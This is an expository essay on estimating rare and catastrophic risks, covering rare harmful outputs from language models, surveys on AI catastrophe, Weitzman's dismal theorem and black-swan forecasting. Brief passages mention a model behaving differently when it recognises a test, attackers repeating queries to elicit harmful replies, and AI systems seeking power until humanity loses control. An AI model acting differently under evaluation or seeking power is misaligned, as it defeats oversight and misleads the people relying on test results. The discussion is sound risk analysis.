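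If each stage keeps the worst tenth of the prompts, four stages reach the worst one in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long replies. The method doesn't assume a shape for the tail, but its estimates changed substantially when the researchers changed the random source of prompts. They caution that none of these estimates measures how often the behaviour would occur in deployment.

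Estimators that extrapolate can also overestimate risk. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one such estimator, QLD, overestimates the probabilities of rare outputs, and that the bias is worst for the rarest outputs.

### When deployment differs from the test

All of these forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ. If one risky kind of query supplies the whole tail, and users send it ten times as often after release, every tail probability rises tenfold, even if the fitted line was perfect. In the password game, drawing the test prompts only from the mildest group and the deployment prompts from the others increased the squared error from 3.1 to 13.8. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost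 identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount far enough into the tail.

Attackers deliberately change the mix of queries. The formula for aggregate risk assumes that each query gets one reply, but someone who finds a query with a 2% chance of success can send it again. After 35 attempts, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 50%. An attacker can also use the replies to write better queries, so the queries are no longer independent draws from any fixed distribution.

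The problem is more serious if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because the same query then has different elicitation probabilities in testing and deployment. The test scores may still lie on a straight line, but that line describes only how the model behaves in tests. Adding more test queries would make the forecast more precise without correcting it.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and refitting the line as real queries arrive. This shortens the extrapolation and accounts for gradual changes in what users ask. To avoid the problem of the model recognising tests, the developer would have to estimate the probabilities from replies in real use, where each query usually gets only one reply.

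## Estimating the chance of catastrophe from uncertain inputs

Forecasters estimate the chance that advanced AI causes a global catastrophe by breaking the catastrophe into steps, estimating the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and multiplying these probabilities. They can't measure the chance by testing, the way a developer can measure how often a model gives harmful replies. The estimates are opinions, and for some steps they range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

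Alex Bates, a health economist, treats the spread of opinion about each step as a probability distribution. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), prefers to state a lower and an upper bound. Both methods describe forecasters' beliefs about how dangerous future systems will be, rather than how capable.

### An empty galaxy

Bates took the method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), which examines why we see no other civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. Researchers usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations, N, with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors such as the rate of star formation and the share of habitable planets where life begins. Most researchers use a single best guess for each factor.

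Multiplying best guesses can hide a large chance of an extreme outcome. Suppose the chance of a civilisation arising at a star is the product of nine factors, and we know only that each lies between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. With 100 billion stars, we would expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of an empty galaxy would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when Sandberg and colleagues drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

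The expected number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations. In the second, a minority of draws with many civilisations supplies most of that average, and the median is only about 9. The chance that one particular star has a civilisation is also one in a billion in both. The calculations differ only for the stars taken together, because every star shares the same unknown factors, so if life is very unlikely to begin at one star, it is very unlikely to begin at any of the others.

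For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues collected published estimates of each factor, randomly picked one for each, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. N had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, with a 30% chance of being below 1. They then replaced the published estimates with their own judgments, including a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude for the rate at which life begins. The mean remained high at 27 million, but the median fell to 0.32 and the chance of N being below 1 rose to 52%.

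### Forty-two opinions on six steps

In 2022, Bates applied the resampling method to AI in an essay for a contest run by a charitable fund. The fund estimated a 15% chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, given that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). It had said that an estimate below 3% would greatly change its plans.

The steps came from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, who estimated a risk of about 5% by 2070 and later raised it to about 10%. In Bates's version, there must be strong incentives to build advanced systems, and making them safe must be hard. Nobody must deliberately order the AI to cause human extinction, because that would be misuse rather than loss of control. Some systems must then seek power in harmful ways, this must grow until humanity permanently loses control, and the result must be an existential catastrophe.

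Bates asked readers of several websites about AI risk for a probability at each of six steps, and 42 people answered. A program then built 5,000 synthetic forecasts, each time picking one answer for each step, possibly from different people, and multiplying the six probabilities.

The risk was below 1% in 33.2% of the synthetic forecasts and above 35% in 7.6%. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not under 3%. The essay's summary figure is 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, we convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), average the logarithms of the odds, and convert the result back to a probability.

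Bates reports that almost every respondent had put the overall risk above 1.6%. The figure is low because one low answer is enough to make a product small, and high answers to the other questions can't make up for it. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that unchanged.

### The probability to bet on

Several commenters objected that 1.6% isn't the probability of a catastrophe, even if Bates's distribution is right. If world i has probability wᵢ and a risk of pᵢ, then

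P(catastrophe) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ

The overall chance of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of the risk over possible worlds, which was 9.65% in Bates's simulation. One commenter pointed out that the simulation's results rule out an overall chance as low as 1.6%. If there is a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%.

Another commenter offered a bet. We win if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. Our chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean of these chances is 25%, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a chance of about 9%. Suppose a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. The bet gains $5 on average if we use 25%, but seems to lose about $11 if we use 9%. Someone who played many times, with a new second coin each time,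 would win about a quarter of the games and gain about $5 per game.

For independent inputs, the arithmetic mean doesn't depend on how uncertain they are:

E[X₁X₂…X₆] = E[X₁] E[X₂] … E[X₆]

If a catastrophe requires two steps, and the probability of each is independently equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their average is 25%, which is also what we get by calling each step 50% and ignoring the uncertainty. The risk is below 10% in three of the four cases, but the 81% case raises the average to 25%.

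When a commenter asked for the product of the plain averages in the survey, Bates calculated 9.74%, almost the same as the 9.65% from 5,000 simulations. Missing answers and random sampling explain the small difference.

| How to combine the survey answers | Risk |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Arithmetic mean for each step, then multiply | 9.74% |
| Synthetic forecasts, arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
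| Synthetic forecasts, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Each person's own six answers multiplied, arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Each person's own six answers multiplied, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |

The table shows that the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from changing the type of average twice, although Bates presented it as the effect of taking uncertainty seriously. Replacing the geometric mean with the arithmetic mean for each step halves the figure, and returning to the geometric mean for the final products then divides it by six.

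In two large comparisons that commenters cited, the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean for combining people's forecasts of the same event. Jaime Sevilla usually recommends the geometric mean, but he recommends the arithmetic mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and Bates's possible worlds are mutually exclusive. The synthetic forecasts also aren't anyone's considered view, so the evidence about combining real people's forecasts doesn't clearly apply to them.

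The geometric mean is also very sensitive to the lowest answers. At a commenter's suggestion, Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, and the headline figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

Bates replied that the choice of average was a weak preference and a side issue. A funder should look at the whole distribution, because the best strategy for a low-risk world may differ from the best one for a high-risk world, and a plan designed for the average risk may suit neither. This is a good reason to report the distribution, but it doesn't support the claim that experts have overestimated the probability of catastrophe by almost a factor of ten.

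### When the uncertainty changes the answer

The rule about products holds only for independent inputs. For two inputs in general,

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

where the covariance is positive if the two inputs tend to be high together. Here are the two steps from above, each still equally likely to be 10% or 90%.

| Relation between the steps | Possible products | Probability of catastrophe |
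|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1%, 9%, 9%, 81% | 25% |
| Both high or both low | 1%, 81% | 41% |
| One high, the other low | 9% | 9% |

Real forecasters' answers tend to be high or low together. A commenter imagined one person who gives 10% for all six steps and another who gives 99%. Their overall risks are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If we shuffle their answers as Bates did, the average is 2.6%. The effect is smaller in the actual survey, where the product of each respondent's answers averages 17.3% and shuffling cuts this to 9.65%.

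Bates called this the essay's biggest limitation but doubted that it was fatal, because most of the correlation involved one step and merging related steps hardly changed the geometric mean. But shuffling cuts the total probability of catastrophe by almost half. Shuffling would be justified only if pessimism about one step were unrelated to pessimism about the next.

A single forecaster can avoid the problem by answering strictly conditional questions. In the second row of the table, someone who learns that the first step has happened should become 90% sure that both probabilities are high. The chance of the second step is then 82%, so the chance of both steps is 0.5 × 0.82, the correct 41%.

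Uncertainty also matters if the same unknown risk applies many times, as it does to the stars. Bates gives the example of a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then says that houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% chance and all others 1%. For the average to be 10%, there must be an 18% chance that Smith wired the house. If the owner repairs any fire damage but never replaces the wiring, a known annual risk of 10% gives a 41% chance of at least one fire in five years. Uncertainty about who wired the house lowers that to 22%, because the fires are concentrated in the houses Smith wired. The same would apply to AI if companies build many dangerous systems that share an unknown level of risk, though Bates's chain of steps allows for only one such system.

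The owner also gains by finding out who did the wiring. Suppose a fire costs $100,000, and rewiring costs $12,000 and lowers the risk of fire over the next year to 1%. An owner who knows only the 10% average should leave the wiring alone and expect to lose $10,000. An owner who checks first will rewire only if Smith did the work, which lowers the expected cost to $3,200. The check is worth up to $6,800, even though the average risk before checking is still 10%. If every house had a risk of exactly 10%, the check would be worth nothing.

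Decisions with a threshold work similarly. A government that would stop AI development only if the risk were above 35% would not stop it on an estimate of 9.65%, but on Bates's figures there is a 7.6% chance that research would find a risk that high. Bates wanted funders to spend more on learning whether the risk is high or low, and thought the most useful question was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take control. Respondents who called themselves experts put the chance that people would fail at about three in four, and the other respondents put it at about one in two.

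But the survey doesn't measure how much of the uncertainty research could resolve. One respondent may answer 50% because the outcome depends on future accidents that no research could predict. Another may answer 50% because they think the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, and expect research to settle which. Bates's method treats these answers alike. The figures of 33.2% and 7.6% reflect disagreement between respondents, and leave out the uncertainty within each person's answer. A low answer may also depend on things people can still change, such as how carefully companies test their systems.

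### Bounds in place of a distribution

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that probability suits randomness better than ignorance, and that our uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance. The brief starts with a six-sided die. We have seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, because one face has a star, and at most 4/6, because two faces are blank. We could give a single estimate of 1/3, the share of stars among the faces we have seen, but the evidence is consistent with the whole range.

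Lohn calls the lower figure Belief and the upper one Plausibility, terms from a branch of mathematics known as Dempster–Shafer theory. An expert states three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

The main AI example comes from a study in which a group of people concerned about AI gave a 25% chance of extinction by 2100 and a group of sceptics gave 0.1%. A 25% probability could come from someone who thinks they know everything relevant, with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0], or from someone with almost no evidence either way, with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. Plausibility is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second. The two groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and differ only in how much evidence they see against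 it. The study didn't measure this, and Lohn recommends that policymakers always ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side.

These conversions use p = C/(C + N), which divides the ignorance in proportion to the evidence. Lohn also describes ignorance as equivalent to a prior of 0.5, but dividing it equally gives 5/12 instead of 1/3 for the die, and 0.499 instead of 0.25 for the expert with almost no evidence. Anyone who turns a triplet into a probability still has to choose a prior.

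Combining experts' opinions requires further choices. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32, because either expert's evidence would be enough. If the rest is certainty of no catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other, with a total conflict of 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29. Dempster's rule removes this conflict and rescales what remains, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance. As a middle case, Lohn treats each expert as only 30% reliable, which turns 70% of each opinion into ignorance.

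| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty, but experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty, but experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The same two opinions give a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful for people who read the same papers about AI. For shared evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works roughly like an average and gives a Belief of 0.052 in the middle case. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce paradoxical results and that experts have had little practice at stating such numbers. In his view, the main purpose is to communicate the uncertainty more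 clearly, and a triplet does show a difference that can't be seen from 25% alone.

### Deciding with bounds

The brief gives no rule for turning the bounds into a decision. With a single probability p, a precaution that costs c and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking when p > c/L. If the precaution costs 1% of the loss, an expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] should take it. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the bounds are 0.001 and 0.997. The threshold of 0.01 lies between them, so an expert with this triplet would take the precaution if planning for the worst case, but not if waiting for positive evidence.

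A common compromise weights the upper bound by α and the lower bound by 1 − α. Here any α above 0.9% favours the precaution. If the precaution cost half of the loss, α would have to be above 50% to favour it. The triplet does not determine α, so α is as much a guess as the prior that the bounds were meant to replace.

We also can't use bounds to work out how much to pay for information. A homeowner who knows only that the risk of fire is between 1% and 50% can't work out that checking the wiring is worth $6,800, because that figure depends on the 18% chance that Smith did the work. Bounds settle a decision only when both fall on the same side of c/L, so they are useful for finding cases where the experts' ignorance doesn't affect what we should do.

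### Too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject all estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI as a basis for government action. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have neither comparable past events nor a reliable theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the published probabilities as guesses.

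Estimates of the risk of catastrophe vary widely. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record can't show whether someone overestimates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but rounds anything below 1% up to 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, identifying the better forecaster would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score.

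Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores separately. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and by my calculation roughly 100,000 questions are enough for the logarithmic score.

Roughly 1,000 questions are enough if they are all about events whose true probability is below 1%. A simpler check is to count how many of the predicted events happen. If a forecaster gives 300 independent events a 1% chance each and none of them happens, the forecasts were probably too high. The main obstacle is the missing reference class, since nobody has 300 events comparable to human extinction from AI.

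A forecaster who is unsure whether a risk is tiny or large does best under a proper scoring rule by reporting the mean. The mean is also the probability to bet on for a single yes-or-no event, as in the game with two coins. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that the median may be closer to what we intuitively call the forecaster's true belief, but the median describes the risk in a typical possible world rather than the overall probability of the event.

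Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them. For catastrophic risks, they want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development. They put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because a government that limits people's freedom must give them a justification they could reasonably accept.

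A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either, and that a policy should also be acceptable if the risk turns out to be high. This weakens the argument from unreliable estimates to a particular policy, though it doesn't make the estimates more reliable. A government that declines a precaution costing c against a loss of L is acting as if the probability of the loss were below c/L, whether or not it states a number. It can still reasonably demand better evidence before adopting costly or irreversible measures. The larger the loss, the smaller the probability needed to justify a precaution, and if the possible loss has no upper limit, any positive probability has to be taken into account.

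## Climate change and the argument that unknown variance makes expected loss infinite

In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman published the best-known argument that draws a conclusion about extreme outcomes from an unknown variance. His "dismal theorem" implies that the expected loss from climate change can be infinite if nobody knows how widely the possible effects of warming vary. The unknown variance is that of a distribution describing an economist's belief about how much people will be able to consume in about two centuries.

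The mathematics is mostly sound, but the expected loss is infinite only because of outcomes in which people lose practically everything. Any limit on how bad an outcome can be makes the expected loss finite. Economists disagree about how much of Weitzman's argument still holds with such a limit.

### Geweke's result

The argument starts from *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) by the economist John Geweke. CRRA stands for constant relative risk aversion. It describes the power functions that economists commonly use to measure how much people value consumption, c:

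U(c) = c^(1−η) / (1 − η)

The parameter η is the relative risk aversion. With η = 2, a common choice, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone whose consumption has doubled.

Let y = ln c, with density f(y). If η is above 1, expected utility is

−(1/(η − 1)) ∫ e^(−(η−1)y) f(y) dy

As consumption approaches zero, y goes to minus infinity and the exponential grows without limit. If y is normal with known mean and variance, its density shrinks faster than the exponential grows, and the integral is finite. If y follows Student's t with ν degrees of freedom, the density shrinks only in proportion to |y|^(−(ν+1)) in the tail. With η = 2, ν = 5 and a scale of 1, going from 10 to 20 units below the centre divides the density by about 60 but multiplies the exponential by about 22,000. The integral is infinite for any finite ν, so expected utility does not exist.

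If η is below 1, the upper tail causes the same problem. For example, η = 0 gives the expected value of c itself:

E[c] = ∫ e^y f(y) dy

A quantity whose logarithm follows a t distribution has an infinite mean. For example, the five-model forecast of METR's time horizon at the end of 2026 has a median of 62 hours but an infinite mean.

Geweke called the existence of expected utility "fragile". Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues (2011) point out in *On the stability of the CRRA utility under high degrees of uncertainty* that the data often can't distinguish between distributions that lead to very different conclusions. With enough degrees of freedom, a t distribution is almost identical to a normal one, yet expected utility is finite under the normal and infinite under the t.

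### Weitzman's theorem

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) starts with 22 published studies of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Averaging them gave about a 5% chance of more than 7°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 10°C.

Most of these studies left out the greenhouse gases that warming could release from thawing soils. A standard formula for climate sensitivity is 1.2/(1 − g), where g is the strength of the feedbacks. A sensitivity of 7°C implies g = 0.83, and 10°C implies g = 0.88. Adding 0.067 to g for the extra gases raises these sensitivities to 11.5°C and 22.6°C. Weitzman rounded the result to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called these figures extremely crude.

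His theorem doesn't depend on them. Let Y be the logarithm of future consumption divided by present consumption, and suppose

Y = μ + sZ

where Z has mean 0 and variance 1. The mean μ is known, but the scale s is not. The economist has n independent observations of Y and a prior for s proportional to s^(−k). If Z is normal, the predictive distribution for Y is a t distribution whose density shrinks like |y|^(−(n+k)). (Weitzman gives it n + k degrees of freedom, but the usual count is n + k − 1.)

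Weitzman measured the cost of this uncertainty by how much present consumption people would give up for one extra unit in the future that they were sure to receive. This is

E[M] = β E[e^(−ηY)]

where β discounts the future. By Geweke's argument, E[M] is infinite. It remains infinite for any β above zero, so economists can't avoid the problem by discounting the future more heavily.

The theorem doesn't require Z to be normal. If Z is uniform, for example, there is a worst possible outcome for any known s, but s has no upper limit. The posterior density of s shrinks only like s^(−(n+k)), while the harm from a bad draw grows exponentially with s, so the average over s is still infinite.

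### More data and a lower limit on consumption

More observations make the tail shrink faster, but never as fast as the exponential grows. They only mean that consumption has to fall further before the integrand starts rising. Suppose the observed deviations of Y from a known mean of zero have a root-mean-square size of 0.2, so consumption usually stays within about 20% of its present level. With η = 2 and the usual prior (k = 1), the integrand starts rising when consumption falls to about 3% of its present level if there are six observations, and to about one five-millionth if there are thirty.

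Weitzman therefore assumed a lowest level of consumption, D, below which people die. He derived it from λ, the rate at which people trade consumption for a lower risk of death:

D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1))

For an individual, λ is about 100 times annual consumption, based on estimates of the value of a statistical life. With η = 2, D is then about 1% of present consumption. Weitzman thought λ should be much higher for the survival of civilisation, but he didn't know how much higher. His theorem shows that E[M] grows without limit as λ does.

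We can calculate E[M] for the example with six observations, ignoring discounting. If s were known to be 0.2, it would be 1.08.

| λ | Lowest consumption, as a share of today's | E[M] |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 14 |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 400 |

About three quarters of the 400 in the last row comes from outcomes with a total probability of one in three billion. A simulation with a million runs would almost certainly miss those outcomes and give an answer of about 1.1. Weitzman warned that the simulations climate economists use can have this problem, and recommended deliberately sampling more of the worst outcomes.

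With thirty observations instead of six, E[M] is only 1.09 even when λ is a million. Weitzman accepted that for any fixed λ, enough data brings E[M] to its true value. But for any fixed amount of data, a large enough λ makes E[M] as large as we like. His conclusion is therefore strongest when there is little data and the worst possible loss is very uncertain.

The limit on consumption also determines how much people would pay to avoid a catastrophe. With η = 2, they would give up a share w of their consumption to remove a probability q of death, where

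w = λq / (1 + λq)

Weitzman's example has λ = 1,000 and q = 0.5%, which gives w = 83%. With λ = 100, w falls to 33%. If q is one in a million and λ is 1,000, people would pay only 0.1%. So if λ is finite, people can largely ignore sufficiently unlikely catastrophes. The 83% depends on the catastrophe having a probability of one in 200, which is high enough to matter in any ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

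### When the tail is fat enough

The economist William Nordhaus, who pioneered the modelling of climate policy, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus 2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He described two of them in a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010). Utility must fall to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, and low levels of consumption must be probable enough for the integral to diverge.

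A fat tail alone isn't sufficient. Suppose the density of consumption is proportional to c^k near zero, where k now measures how quickly the density vanishes. Expected utility is finite if

k > η − 2

and E[M] is finite if k > η − 1. With k = 1.5 and η = 2.5, expected utility is finite. Nordhaus says that expected marginal utility, which determines E[M], is finite too, but it lies exactly on the boundary and diverges.

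This reply changes which variable has the fat tail. Nordhaus gives a power-law tail to 1/c, where c is consumption, whereas Weitzman gives one to the logarithm of c. Weitzman's tail is much fatter, because the chance that consumption falls below a tiny level shrinks only like a power of that level's logarithm. Nordhaus's point is correct but doesn't refute the theorem under Weitzman's assumptions.

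The choice between these tails depends partly on how much harm high temperatures would do. Many climate models multiply consumption by 1/(1 + γT²), where T is the warming. Weitzman thought exp(−γT²) more plausible at high temperatures. The table compares the two formulas, with γ set in each so that 2.5°C of warming causes a 2.5% loss.

| Warming | Consumption left, 1/(1 + γT²) | Consumption left, exp(−γT²) |
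|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 91% | 90% |
| 10°C | 71% | 67% |
| 20°C | 38% | 20% |
| 30°C | 21% | 3% |

The two formulas give nearly the same results over the range where economists have any evidence. But if temperature has a power-law tail, E[M] can be finite with the first formula and is always infinite with the second.

Nordhaus also looked for evidence that would limit the tail. He argued that the geological record gives a secure, though fairly high, upper limit on climate sensitivity. He also found that falls in consumption in two databases of past economic disasters did not have a fat enough tail for the theorem to apply.

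*Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009) answered that limiting the temperature doesn't limit the loss of welfare, because nobody knows the damage at the maximum temperature. The two formulas support Weitzman, since they give quite different losses at 20°C. But both give a finite loss for any fixed maximum temperature, so the theorem would apply only if uncertainty about damage were unlimited. The historical data are weaker evidence for Nordhaus, because no past disaster resembles 20°C of warming.

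### Limiting the loss

Nordhaus considered unlimited utility loss unrealistic. If zero consumption were infinitely bad, people should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy the Earth, even if the probability of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves this way, and Nordhaus suggested treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so.

Expected loss is finite for any distribution of consumption if utility is bounded in the tail that made the loss infinite. *Expected utility and catastrophic consumption risk* (2016) derives the exact conditions on the utility function under which expected utility and marginal utility stay finite when the distribution has fat tails.

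Weitzman had already accepted a limit by introducing λ. He replied that replacing infinity with a very large number doesn't help much if that number depends on a limit nobody can justify. He also pointed out that Nordhaus used a power utility function in his own models. If its behaviour near zero is unacceptable, conclusions from those models may also depend on an arbitrary choice.

Weitzman is right that the limit can matter a great deal, but it doesn't always. In the six-observation example, raising λ from 100 to 1,000 increases E[M] by only about 3%. An analyst can try a range of limits, and Weitzman's objection applies if the decision changes within that range.

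A more basic objection is that the theorem doesn't include the effect of any policy, and a decision depends on how much an action changes the expected loss. If an asteroid is too large for anyone to deflect, the harm it would do shouldn't affect how much we spend on deflection. And if every available policy leaves some chance of an infinite loss, all of them have an expected utility of minus infinity, so expected utility can't rank them.

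Weitzman's measure, E[M], is the price of a unit of consumption that people will receive even in the worst possible world. No actual climate policy can guarantee such a unit. Weitzman wrote that a willingness to pay approaching 100% of consumption doesn't mean society should spend 100% on climate change, so his answers don't refute this objection. The objection doesn't settle whether cutting emissions would reduce the tail enough to be worth the cost.

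### Limiting the variance

Another way to avoid the infinity is to change the prior for the scale. Weitzman's priors are powers of s, so they leave a power-law tail however large k is. In a footnote, he says that a finite answer requires a prior that shrinks faster than any power of 1/s.

With normal data and a known standard deviation s, E[M] is proportional to exp(η²s²/2). When s is unknown, E[M] is finite only if the prior on s shrinks fast enough to offset this growth. An exponential prior, proportional to e^(−s), shrinks faster than any power of s but still makes E[M] infinite. A half-normal prior, proportional to exp(−s²/2τ²), makes it finite if τ is less than 1/η. With η = 2, E[M] is finite for τ = 0.49 and infinite for τ = 0.51, although the data could never distinguish these two priors.

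The economist could instead set a maximum for s. The next table shows the results for the same six observations, with no lower limit on consumption.

| Largest s allowed | Probability of a larger s without the limit | E[M] |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3,800 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 1 in 230,000 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1 in 2.6 million | 6.7 |
| 4 | 1 in 14 million | 590,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 54 million | 6 trillion |

Weitzman predicted this result. A limit on s makes the answer finite, but that answer depends on prior knowledge the economist may not have. If two economists disagree only about whether s could lie between 2 and 5, a range with a probability of about four in a million, their answers differ by a factor of five trillion.

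The disagreement disappears if they also limit the loss. With λ = 1,000, E[M] is at most 1.18 wherever they set the limit on s. Limiting the loss is therefore more reliable than limiting the variance, at least in this example.

Ñíguez and colleagues propose another distribution for log consumption, a normal density multiplied by a polynomial. It can make extreme outcomes more likely than a normal distribution does, but all its exponential moments are finite. They show that expected utility remains finite when the polynomial's coefficients are unknown. But the normal density has a fixed scale, so the tail eventually shrinks at a known rate. Fixing the scale assumes away the uncertainty that Weitzman's theorem is about.

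Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared much more about the basic ideas than about the technical form of his argument. One of those ideas is that the case for caution depends on how much we know about the risk. He thought the case was weaker for asteroids than for climate change, because asteroids' orbits and past collisions provide good evidence. His list of other possible catastrophes included runaway computer systems, but he didn't analyse them.

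### Re-estimating the tail as data arrive

Weitzman's theorem concerns the limit of the tail. In *Understanding Uncertainty Shocks and the Role of Black Swans*, Orlik and Veldkamp (2022) studied how the estimated chance of an extreme but possible event changes over time. They simulated a forecaster who predicts US economic growth each quarter from late 1968 to 2022, using only the figures available at the time.

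The forecaster starts with a normal variable X, part of which persists from one quarter to the next, and converts it into growth, y:

y = (e^(gX) − 1) / g

A negative g stretches the lower tail and compresses the upper one, so severe recessions are more likely than equally large booms. Every quarter, the forecaster uses Bayes' rule and data from the previous 18 years to update estimates of g, the variances and the other parameters. The true variances are constant in the model, so any large change in the forecaster's uncertainty comes mainly from learning.

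Orlik and Veldkamp measured uncertainty by the standard deviation of the forecast for the next quarter. This measure averaged 3.15 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.76. When they fixed the parameters, the average fell to 2.65 and the standard deviation to 0.02. Uncertainty changed about half as much in a normal model with unknown parameters as in the skewed model, so both learning and skewness matter.

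They defined a black swan as growth below −10% at an annual rate. Under a normal distribution with the historical mean and standard deviation, this has a 0.28% chance of happening in any quarter, so it would happen about once a century. In the skewed model, the estimated probability rose from 0.04% in early 2007 to over 18% in the third quarter of 2009. Changes in the probability of a black swan explained 60–80% of the variation in uncertainty, depending on how they defined one.

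The tail estimate rose without a crash in the data. Growth was mostly good between the second quarter of 1971 and the first quarter of 1973, and the estimates changed over that period as follows.

| Estimate | 1971 Q2 | 1973 Q1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean growth | 3.62% | 4.02% |
| Standard deviation | 3.40 | 3.41 |
| Skewness | −0.46 | −0.67 |
| Density at −13.4% growth | 0.46% | 0.93% |

Good quarters raised the estimated mean, which left the earlier recessions further below it. The forecaster therefore inferred more negative skewness, and the estimated density five standard deviations below the mean doubled.

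Small surprises can have large effects because forecasters observe ordinary outcomes often but have to infer the probability of extreme ones from the fitted curve. Even with a normal curve, raising the standard deviation by 10% more than quadruples the chance of exceeding a threshold that was four standard deviations above the mean. Extreme outcomes also affect the variance strongly, because it depends on squared distances from the mean.

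The model's average forecast was 2.2%, close to the 2.31% average in a survey of professional forecasters, while actual growth averaged 2.63%. The similar forecasts suggest that professionals may learn as the model does, although their pessimism could have other causes. The survey also asks for the probabilities of several ranges of growth, but it groups everything below −2% into one range, so the implied uncertainty was about the same in 2008 as in 2003. A survey of AI forecasters would have the same problem if it grouped all extreme outcomes into a single answer.

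Geweke's result also affects the study's measure of uncertainty. Orlik and Veldkamp give the variances inverse-gamma distributions, as in the derivation of Student's t, and then apply an exponential to X. The exact mean and standard deviation of forecast growth are therefore infinite whenever g isn't zero. Their program produces finite values because it averages over a limited number of sampled parameters, and with 18 years of quarterly data it would practically never sample the values that make the exact ones infinite. The estimated probability of a black swan is still finite, since a probability can't exceed one.
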